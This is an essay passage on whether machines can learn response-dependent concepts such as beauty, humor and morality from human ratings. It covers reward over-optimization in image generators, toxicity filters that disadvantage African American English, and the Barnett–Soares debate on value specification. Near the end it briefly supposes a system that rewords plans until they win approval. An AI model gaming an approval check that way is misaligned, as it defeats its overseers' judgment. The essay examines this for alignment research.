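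Real art does poorly by the same standard. About 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, the collection that Ryu and Yanaka used to study personal taste, averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, lower than most modern image generators, although BLIP matched the paintings with their descriptions well. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive AI-generated pictures often score between 10 and 15. In a poster about the same work, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) report that HPSv3 also gave higher scores to polished versions of socially critical pictures, on themes such as war and pollution, in all 20 pairs they tested.

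Guo and colleagues don't call this a technical failure, since the scorers do what their makers intended. HPSv3's makers trained it only on pairs of images where confidence in the annotators' shared choice exceeded 95%. This filter removes noise, but also most cases where tastes differ. Carla, who dislikes detail in paintings, would have little influence on such a scorer, and a generator trained to raise its scores would give her more detail the longer it trained.

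A better scorer can fix the duplicated limbs, because hardly anyone wants them. But a more accurate prediction of average taste might favor smiling faces even more, so fixing the lack of angry faces requires giving the generator a different target, such as the user's request.

Some generators already manage this. Google's Nano Banana followed the unusual requests best of the ten tested, and it also makes conventionally attractive pictures. Flux Krea did best of the Flux versions. Its developers took a version of Flux that had not yet been trained on preferences and trained it toward their own team's taste. The narrower target and the different starting point may each have helped, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

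### Generators of jokes

In 2022, Hessel and colleagues suggested training caption-writing models on the scores of their ranking models. The usual way to do this is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a scorer learns from people's choices and a generator then trains on its scores. A simpler method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains the generator on the choices without a separate scorer.

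Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Humor in AI*, with a dataset of over 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from the *New Yorker* contest. They found that RLHF and DPO had clear limits on this creative task, and that GPT-4 and Claude wrote less funny captions than the best human contestants. These results are for old models, and came before fine-tuned GPT-4o ranked captions about as well as experts did. But *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* acknowledges that this later success may not capture what makes humor hard to generate.

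A scorer can also choose among finished jokes without changing the model that writes them. Researchers could try this in MWAHAHA, the SemEval-2026 competition in humor generation. Teams had to write jokes about a news headline or containing certain words, and people compared the results in pairs. Tikhonov and Ivanov, whose system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish, argue that choosing the funniest joke is now harder than writing plausible ones.

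For each prompt, Tikhonov and Ivanov had Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 list associations and combine them into 50 jokes. They removed jokes that broke the rules or nearly repeated each other, and ranked the rest with the preference model trained on visitors to Humor Arena. Variety matters because ranking helps only if the jokes differ. Tikhonov and Ivanov cite a 2023 experiment by Jentzsch and Kersting in which over 90% of 1,008 jokes by ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25.

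The selection example gives a rough idea of how much the ranking could help. If predicted and actual preferences follow a normal distribution, one can convert a model's accuracy on pairs of jokes into a correlation:

> correlation = sin(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

The best of 50 random draws is about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows the expected gain for visitors to Humor Arena, depending on whose choices the scorer learned from.

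| Scorer trained on | Accuracy on Humor Arena | Approximate correlation | Gain from choosing the best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor Arena | 77% | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| Scale AI raters | 66% | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| Reddit | 51% | 0.03 | 0.1 |

A scorer that has learned Reddit's taste would be almost useless for choosing jokes for this audience. The real gains are probably smaller than those in the table, because 50 jokes that good models write about the same headline are more alike than the jokes in the tests. Tikhonov and Ivanov had hoped to adjust their scorer to the competition's judges, but the schedule was too tight, so they used Humor Arena's visitors as a stand-in.

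Their first place in English doesn't show how much the scorer contributed, since they also used strong models and a careful method for writing the jokes. It also doesn't show what would happen if someone trained a model for thousands of steps to get high scores from the scorer. Choosing one of 50 jokes is mild optimization, and a good language model wrote every candidate without feedback from the scorer.

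Other teams relied more on written advice. In *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), the instructions to the model suggest techniques such as playing down something huge. They also rule out jokes at the expense of groups and recommend self-deprecation or jokes about harmless objects instead. According to the paper's title, the system "barely clears the bar." Because headlines are only one source of jokes, *HumorRank* (2026) tests generators on the competition's 300 headline prompts and on 400 others from eight kinds of material, including everyday life and abstract concepts.

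### Text generators steered away from toxicity

The scorer's mistakes matter just as much when developers want less of something and choose the text with the lowest score. For example, one classifier that Sap and colleagues trained flagged 46.3% of harmless tweets in African American English but only 9.0% of those in White-aligned English.

If a developer used this classifier to filter 100,000 harmless posts, 10,000 of them in African American English, it would keep 5,370 of the posts in that dialect and 81,900 of the others. The dialect's share would fall from 10% to about 6%. A language model trained on the remaining posts would have fewer harmless examples of the dialect to learn from.

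Choosing among several outputs can have a stronger effect. Suppose that none of a model's replies are toxic, but 10% are in the dialect and the classifier mistakenly gives those replies toxicity scores one standard deviation higher on average. If the developer generates 20 replies each time and keeps the one with the lowest score, only about 1% of the replies that users see will be in the dialect, with no gain in safety.

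Experiments with real language models found losses of this kind. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that several methods of reducing toxicity made models worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. The paper traced the problem to accidental word associations in the toxicity datasets. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) also found that models became worse at handling text about marginalized groups and text in those groups' dialects.

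Another finding by Welbl and colleagues fits the selection example. After strong measures against toxicity, people often disagreed with the classifier about the texts it still rated as highly toxic. Presumably the measures had removed most of the clear cases, so the classifier's mistakes made up a larger share of those that remained. Both studies used models from before 2022, and developers have since relied more on other kinds of training. But any scorer that treats a group's ordinary words as a warning sign will cause the same loss if a developer optimizes hard enough against it.

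### The exchange about faces

The best-known argument that learned concepts are good enough to optimize for uses pictures of faces. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) responds to Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component from human values, such as the dislike of boredom. Grace replies that faces are fragile in that sense too, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face.

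A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A neural network that learns faces from photographs includes the nose. Grace looked at computer-generated faces on a website and found almost none that were visibly malformed, though one was covered in neon green goo. If machines learn values as well as they learn faces, their errors should be small, and Grace finds it hard to think of a small error in values that would be a disaster.

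Critics answered that the website doesn't search for the most facelike picture possible. Its faces came from two networks trained together, a *generator* that makes pictures and a *discriminator* that is trained to tell them from real photographs. After training, the website needs only the generator, which produces pictures like those in the training data. The critics expect that the image with the highest possible score from a face detector would look nothing like a human face. Early attempts to make pictures by maximizing a classifier's score did produce strange results.

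Grace's defenders replied that nobody has to use a face detector that way. People can use the generator to make a face, and even the picture it rates most typical is an ordinary face. They argued that a future system could likewise choose among realistic plans instead of searching for whatever scores highest. If the system is trained on a scorer, people can keep correcting the scorer as the system improves, roughly as the discriminator learned to catch the generator's mistakes.

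The critics replied that people often want more than a typical result. Someone who asks for a really good essay won't be satisfied with one like those people usually write. To produce a better one, a system has to rank essays by quality, and the scorer it uses has to be accurate on essays unlike those it learned from.

Grace seems right about the kind of error that learning produces. None of the scorers in this section lacked a whole component of beauty or humor, as a hand-written list might. They gave somewhat too much weight to color, or to one audience's jokes. The critics are right that errors that hardly matter in a test can matter a great deal after optimization, and that a face generator's success is little evidence about this. In the example with *s* = 10, a small error in the scorer is enough to cause the problem, and HPS made a similar error.

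The defenders are right that the damage depends on how people use the scorer. Using it to choose among 50 jokes by good models is fairly safe, because the worst outcome is a weak joke that one of the models would have written anyway. But we can't assume developers will always avoid riskier uses, since they already train image generators directly on scores to make the pictures more attractive. The results so far fall between what the two sides expected. The pictures became garish and sometimes had extra limbs, but they still recognizably showed what people had asked for. Optimizing much harder for the score might have produced worse results.

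Faces are also an unusually easy case because almost everyone can tell at a glance when one is wrong. Hong and colleagues could build ArtifactReward from about 200 images because people can see an extra limb. Nobody can check a plan for a hospital or an economy at a glance. If a plan looks excellent to people but would do harm, a scorer trained on their ratings will score it highly, and adding ratings from more people who make the same mistake won't help.

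## Whether these results show that moral concepts can be learned

People could draw opposite conclusions about morality from the results so far. A hopeful reader might argue like this:

1. Funniness, beauty, disgust and offensiveness are response-dependent concepts, and nobody has a short definition of any of them.
2. Machines learn these concepts nearly as well as human agreement allows.
3. Moral concepts differ from them only in degree.
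4. Therefore, machines can learn moral concepts nearly as well as human agreement allows.

A doubtful reader might answer:

1. The more a concept depends on taste and culture, the worse machines learn it, so difficulty grows from color to humor.
2. Morality lies further in the same direction.
3. Therefore, machines will learn moral concepts even less well than they learn humor.

Both arguments place morality on a line that starts at color, and disagree about how far along the line machines can get.

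### How well the premises hold

The hopeful reader's second premise is true of only some results. The best models come within a few percent of the agreement limit for disgust at AI-generated images, but the winning system at HaHackathon reached only about 60% of the limit for funniness. The high figures are also all for average ratings of varied items. If we limit the premise to such ratings, we must also limit the conclusion to say that machines can predict the average moral ratings of varied acts. That is true, but hardly anyone in the dispute still denies it.

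The doubtful reader's premises don't hold in general either, because difficulty doesn't rise steadily from color to humor. If difficulty followed disagreement, morality would be easier to learn than humor, since people agree more about the morality of photographs than about the funniness of short texts. Morality's place in the order also depends largely on who picks the test items. The doubtful reader could pick forum dilemmas that split people evenly, and the hopeful reader could pick simple acts like theft.

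Researchers can also test directly whether models predict moral ratings, so it is a bit odd to argue the point by analogy. Those tests are better evidence than any number of results about jokes. The analogy is more useful for questions the tests leave open, such as whether someone who can predict the ratings has the concept, and what happens in cases that nobody has rated.

### Gaps that true premises would leave

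Even if all its premises are true, the hopeful argument shows at most that machines can learn moral concepts in the sense of predicting people's judgments. A system that can do this may not act on the concepts, just as the con artist doesn't.

Even if morality differs from humor only in degree, it could still lie outside the range in which the same methods work. In the example of the colorful photographs, the picture with *s* = 10 differed from ordinary ones only in degree, but a scorer that was almost perfect on ordinary pictures was badly wrong about it.

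And reaching the agreement limit may not be good enough. When people split evenly over a dilemma, half of them will reject even the best single verdict. That hardly matters when someone is choosing jokes for a calendar, but it does when a hospital is deciding who gets a kidney.

The argument for doubt extrapolates from a trend without accounting for its causes. Models do badly on humor partly because people disagree about it and partly because researchers have too little data on each audience. Neither problem has to be worse for morality, and there is reason to expect the opposite. McDowell (1988) remarks in *Projection and Truth in Ethics* that argument plays little part in comedy, and that trying to persuade someone that a joke is funny usually defeats itself. But people constantly argue about right and wrong, often in writing, so a language model probably has far more explanations of moral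 verdicts to learn from than explanations of why things are funny.

Even if models did learn morality less well than humor, that wouldn't tell us how well they had learned it. A fine-tuned GPT-4o ranked cartoon captions about as well as experts did. A model whose moral judgment was slightly worse than that might be good enough to give advice on etiquette, but not nearly good enough to run a company.

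### Reactions that a thing deserves

Philosophers have the most to say about the premise that morality differs only in degree. John McDowell and David Wiggins defend what others call *sensibility theory*, which compares values with colors. Redness may correspond to a messy collection of physical properties that nobody would group together without human color vision. On their view, we can likewise see what cruel things, or brave things, have in common only if we share, or at least understand, human reactions. They also hold that some acts really are cruel, just as some things really are red.

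This is encouraging for people who train models on human reactions, because it means those reactions contain information about values that a machine couldn't get by studying the physical world alone. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two ways in which even sensibility theorists think values differ from colors. People's senses of humor and shame vary much more than their color vision does, and values depend on which responses are merited.

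McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, says that the relevant responses are "not merely elicited but merited." In Wiggins's formula for goodness, a good thing "calls forth or makes appropriate" a feeling of approval, which covers both possibilities. Ratings record what calls forth approval, but annotators who all gave the same rating could still argue about whether the approval is appropriate.

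People can also criticize their own reactions and try to change them. Someone who used to laugh at people who stutter may come to see that laughter as a defect and stop, whereas nobody can improve their color vision by criticizing it. McDowell therefore describes our understanding of values as a work in progress. A model trained on ratings from 2026 learns the reactions people had at that point, including some they may later regret.

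None of this separates morality from humor, because McDowell's account covers both. In his 1987 lecture *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, McDowell argues against Simon Blackburn's view that people project their feelings onto a world that contains no values. He replies that this explanation works only if we can identify the feeling without already using the concept it is meant to explain. We can do that with nausea, but perhaps not with amusement. People also laugh out of embarrassment, so to pick out the amused laughs we may have to say that they come from finding something funny. McDowell suggests that values may not come from our feelings, as Blackburn says, and that neither may come first.

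McDowell's view makes it harder to choose qualified judges. Hume hoped to recognize good critics by facts that don't depend on our own taste, but McDowell thinks we decide who has a better sense of humor partly by using our own understanding of what is funny. Someone choosing annotators for a moral dataset would likewise have to rely on their own moral views, so people with different views would choose different annotators.

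McDowell also thinks that we can speak of truth in ethics only if we can distinguish giving people reasons from manipulating them. Ratings don't record which of the two changed someone's mind. If a good argument and a slick advertisement each raised a hundred people's approval of a policy from 2 to 5, the ratings would be the same, and a model would need other evidence to identify which change was an improvement.

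If McDowell and Wiggins are right, the important break on the line comes right after color, so humor and morality are on the same side of it, as the hopeful argument requires. But then the high scores show only that models have learned what people react to. Whether they have learned what merits the reaction remains open for both jokes and moral questions.

### Offensive jokes that are still funny

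Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson accept that funny things merit amusement, but they warn against deciding what merits amusement on moral grounds. Someone who infers that an emotion doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it commits what they call the *moralistic fallacy*. *The good fit* (Yao, 2023) repeats two of their examples. In one, somebody concludes that a racist joke isn't funny because it would be wrong to be amused by it. In the other, somebody concludes that a death wasn't sad because the widowed parent ought not to grieve, since grieving would harm the children. The second inference is obviously bad, and D'Arms and Jacobson think the first makes the same mistake.

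Paying an audience to laugh clearly doesn't affect how funny a joke is. It is harder to say whether a joke's cruelty does, because cruelty is a feature of the joke itself. Still, McDowell agrees that a joke in bad taste can be extremely funny.

Humor ratings may reflect moral judgment as well as amusement. If someone gives a racist joke 1 out of 5, they may have found it unfunny, or they may have been amused and refused to reward it. Annotators for HaHackathon rated humor and offense separately, which helps, but we can't tell from the ratings whether they judged the two independently. A model that predicted such ratings perfectly might have learned which jokes people think it is acceptable to laugh at.

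Not everyone accepts the warning. Gaut (1998), in *Just Joking*, describes a moralist who says that sexist and racist jokes were never funny, even though earlier generations laughed at them. Yao agrees that the wrongness of an emotion doesn't make it inaccurate, just as the wickedness of holding a belief doesn't make the belief false. But she thinks that feeling the right things depends on caring about the right things, so accuracy is partly a moral achievement. On this view, someone who finds a stranger's humiliation hilarious may be failing to see it for what it is. A model would then need to understand some morality to learn *funny* completely, so morality couldn't simply be a harder concept to learn after humor.

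D'Arms and Jacobson also give a reason to think that morality differs in kind. Olson (2023) explains in a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* that they define the funny and the disgusting by the emotions they merit, but deny that wrongness works in the same way. Guilt would be an obvious candidate for the emotion that defines wrongness, but they think it can also fit an act that was morally required. In Greek myth, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek fleet can succeed at Troy. D'Arms and Jacobson say that even if this was what he morally ought to do, guilt would still fit, because he betrayed his child. A model that identified exactly which acts merit guilt would therefore misclassify this act as wrong if its output were used as a test of wrongness.

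Olson objects that the sacrifice could be wrong in one respect, as the betrayal of a daughter, but permissible overall, and that Agamemnon's guilt could be a fitting response to that betrayal. This reply seems reasonable, and it is compatible with the view that morality differs from humor only in degree. But it also means that a dataset would have to distinguish "wrong in some way" from "wrong overall," which a single scale from immoral to moral doesn't do.

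More seriously, nobody has a good procedure for finding out what merits a reaction. D'Arms and Jacobson defend anger by arguing that it reflects a concern that is deep, meaning people could get rid of it only with great sacrifice, if at all, and wide, meaning it shows up in many parts of human psychology. Olson points out that fear of outsiders might pass the same test. D'Arms and Jacobson do exclude tendencies that critical reflection undermines, but Olson asks why the desire to retaliate should survive such reflection if the fear of outsiders doesn't. Until somebody answers that, researchers can't label items by merit. They can't use high agreement as a substitute either, because a whole population might fear people who are harmless.

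### Disagreement and error

Disagreements about humour are less clearly different from moral disagreements than they seem. If Ana loves a pun and Ben can't stand it, most people would say that neither has made a mistake, whereas they would say that one of them has if the two disagreed about whether it is fine to torture prisoners. But *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement* (Wright, 2021) reports that most theorists have come to reject disagreement without fault as incoherent, even for taste and comedy. If the pun really is funny, it is hard to see how Ben can deny it without being wrong.

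How reliable a majority label is depends heavily on whether disagreement means that some annotators are wrong. If a moral question has a right answer and each of 101 annotators independently has a 60% chance of giving it, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. The annotators split about 60 to 40 in both cases, so agreement statistics will be about the same, and a model that always matches the majority will score 100% in both. This problem usually doesn't arise with taste, because a researcher who wants to know what most people enjoy can find out by counting them.

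A relativist would reply that the danger doesn't exist in ethics either, because a moral answer can only be right by somebody's standards. The philosopher J. L. Mackie wasn't a relativist of this kind, but relativists can use his argument that the wide variation in moral codes is easier to explain by different ways of life than by distorted perceptions of the same moral facts. If the relativist is right, a model only has to learn each person's or society's standards, which is much like learning their taste.

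Etinson (2022) describes a problem with this view in *Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity and 'Des Cannibales'*. If Ana walks past a pond where a child is drowning, her standards require her to help, but an egoist's don't. If each verdict is only true relative to the standards of the person giving it, Ana and the egoist aren't contradicting each other, and it is unclear why they would bother to argue.

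Even a relativist shouldn't treat ratings as final, because people make mistakes by their own standards. In Etinson's examples, Ana might walk past a drowning child because she fails to connect the child with her general belief in helping others, or because she wrongly thinks she would drown too. Someone else might neglect old friends for years before realizing, after a lot of vague guilt, how much those friendships matter to them. In each case, the person's answer differs from what their values would imply if they had the facts right. A model with better information might in principle give an answer closer to those values, but it would score worse if researchers compared it with the person's own answer.

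Wiggins hopes for more agreement than the relativist expects. As evidence, he cites Michel de Montaigne's sixteenth-century essay about the Tupinambá of Brazil, who killed and ate captured enemies. Montaigne explained that they did this for revenge, not food, and reminded French readers that their own neighbors had recently tortured and roasted people alive in the name of religion. Once readers understood what the custom meant, they could recognize the motive and condemn the cruelty in both places. Wiggins suggests asking which verdicts people *could* come to share through reasonable persuasion, rather than which they already share, but he doesn't promise that they will agree.

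If Wiggins is right, present ratings are evidence about morality the way an early poll is evidence about an election. The essay also suggests caution about the survey of norms in 90 societies, because two societies can rate the same behavior differently when it means something different in each, without disagreeing about any moral principle. A model that misses this difference has failed to learn a custom, but it may not have failed to understand morality.

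McDowell denies that blameless disagreement implies relativism, since an argument can be good even if someone, through no fault of their own, can't see its force. This is hard to refute, but it doesn't help a dataset's creators decide which of two sincere annotators is failing to see the force of a good argument.

### Extending a concept to new cases

Even if people agreed about every familiar case and a model had learned all their verdicts, that might not settle what it would say about unfamiliar ones. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has pointed out that people extend their concepts to new cases by drawing on their values. For example, the ordinary use of the word "killing" doesn't settle whether deleting a digital copy of a person would count. People would think about why killing is bad, such as that it takes away someone's future, and ask whether deletion is bad for the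 same reason.

A model that had learned *killing* without that concern might extend the word to new cases by some other feature that the familiar cases share, such as a body that stops breathing. This is another problem of proxies, but here the proxy may work in every case anybody has collected. Color has much less of this problem. Even a shade nobody has seen before lies between shades that people have named, so a model can usually work out its name from theirs.

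Ordinary tests are bad at detecting the difference. Suppose that a model follows a rule that departs from people's rule in one familiar case out of 1,000. A random set of 464 scenarios, as many as GPT-3.5 rated in 2023, would contain no such case with a probability of

> 0.999⁴⁶⁴ ≈ 0.63

Even if the set did contain a case where the two rules give different answers, a single wrong rating would barely change the correlation. Yet the rules might give different answers in half of the cases that a new technology creates.

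Researchers can look for this problem by choosing examples in which a deep value always goes along with a superficial preference, and then separating the two in the test. In one such experiment, nine widely used models tended to follow the superficial preference, and larger models weren't reliably better. This is some evidence for Miles's worry, although a person who had seen only those examples might not have known which feature to follow either.

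People don't always extend their concepts to new cases in the same way. Ana and Ben could agree about every killing in history and still disagree about the digital copy, and then there may be no agreed answer to judge a model against. One can test a new kind of joke by telling it and seeing who laughs. First reactions to a new moral question are less reliable, because people often change their minds after thinking about it, and a system that acts quickly may act before they do.

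### The exchange over GPT-4's moral answers

These problems all arose in a long online argument in 2023 about whether GPT-4 had shown that human values are easier to specify than some people had expected. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, started the argument with the post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. The post concerned the views of Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

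Barnett opened with a caricature of the usual debate. One side would bring up an old essay by Yudkowsky in which a genie, asked to get someone's mother out of a building, throws her out of it. That side would argue that GPT-4 has enough common sense to know that the person didn't mean this, so MIRI ought to admit that it was wrong. MIRI would answer that the difficulty was always in getting an AI to care about human values, not in getting it to understand them, and that the genie knows what the person meant but doesn't care.

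Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected AI to fail at understanding, but claimed more narrowly that GPT-4 was close to solving the *value identification problem* MIRI had described. This is the problem of finding a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones accurately enough for a machine to use. Barnett argued that anybody could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. Making a system act on those answers would be a separate problem.

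Soares replied that nobody had thought it would be hard for an AI to know what to do when a woman is in labor and the car has a flat tire. The hard part, he said, was singling out concepts that are still worth pursuing when a very powerful system optimizes for them. (The critics in the exchange about faces made a similar point.) Barnett answered that if ordinary people could do this, GPT-4 nearly could too, and asked Soares to name something that people could do but models wouldn't be able to by, say, 2028. Soares said that ordinary people couldn't single out such concepts, at least not directly or in a form that one could connect to a superintelligent system.

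Barnett's side found this puzzling because MIRI had often used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the place after being told only to fill a cauldron. Any ordinary person could have told the broom when to stop, so it seemed a strange illustration of a task that requires better moral judgment than any ordinary person has. Soares explained that such stories were a first step for people new to the subject, and that a later step was to point the machine at human judgment instead of trying to list human values.

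Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990, if asked what a superintelligent machine should do, wouldn't come up with this kind of indirect answer, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares admitted that this tests the relevant ability only loosely. It really tests whether a model can have an original idea in philosophy.

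One reader of the exchange noticed that the two sides meant different things by "human values." Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked what they value or would do, while MIRI meant what people would value after an idealized process of reflection. This is nearly McDowell's distinction between the responses that things elicit and those they merit. The confusion is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on giving AI human values, found that most of them never define values and use preferences instead.

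In the first sense, Barnett was largely right, at least about familiar cases. GPT-4.5 later predicted Americans' average ratings of everyday behavior better than any human participant in the study. But using a model's answers as a function is still a problem, because a function should give the same answer for the same outcome. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, retelling the story from another point of view changed about a quarter of the verdicts. A system that needs approval for a plan could therefore search for a description that gets the plan approved.

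Nobody can score GPT-4 or any later model in the second sense, because there is no dataset of what people would conclude after ideal reflection. Soares thought learning values would be fairly manageable if a system could defer to careful people, but that deferring to a language model's picture of people would probably turn out much worse. Small errors in the model's predictions of how people would reflect could add up to very different conclusions. We can't measure those errors with ratings that people made in a few seconds each.

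Both sides agreed that knowing values and acting on them are different. Yudkowsky insisted that getting a concept into an AI's predictions is not the same as getting it into its preferences. One reason is that evidence can correct a false prediction. A model that predicts people will approve of theft will soon turn out to be wrong, but a system that has the wrong preferences can keep them without ever making a false prediction.

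*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a later essay, argues that knowing a moral concept and caring about it are still connected. Today's models have to understand words like "honesty" early in their development, so they already have the concept when training starts to shape what they aim for. By contrast, evolution couldn't make our ancestors pursue genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. Already having the concept does make a model more likely to end up caring about honesty, though nobody knows how much more likely. A model that cares about honesty and one that merely knows what people call honest could give identical ratings, so the evidence would have to come from what models do when honesty puts them at a disadvantage.
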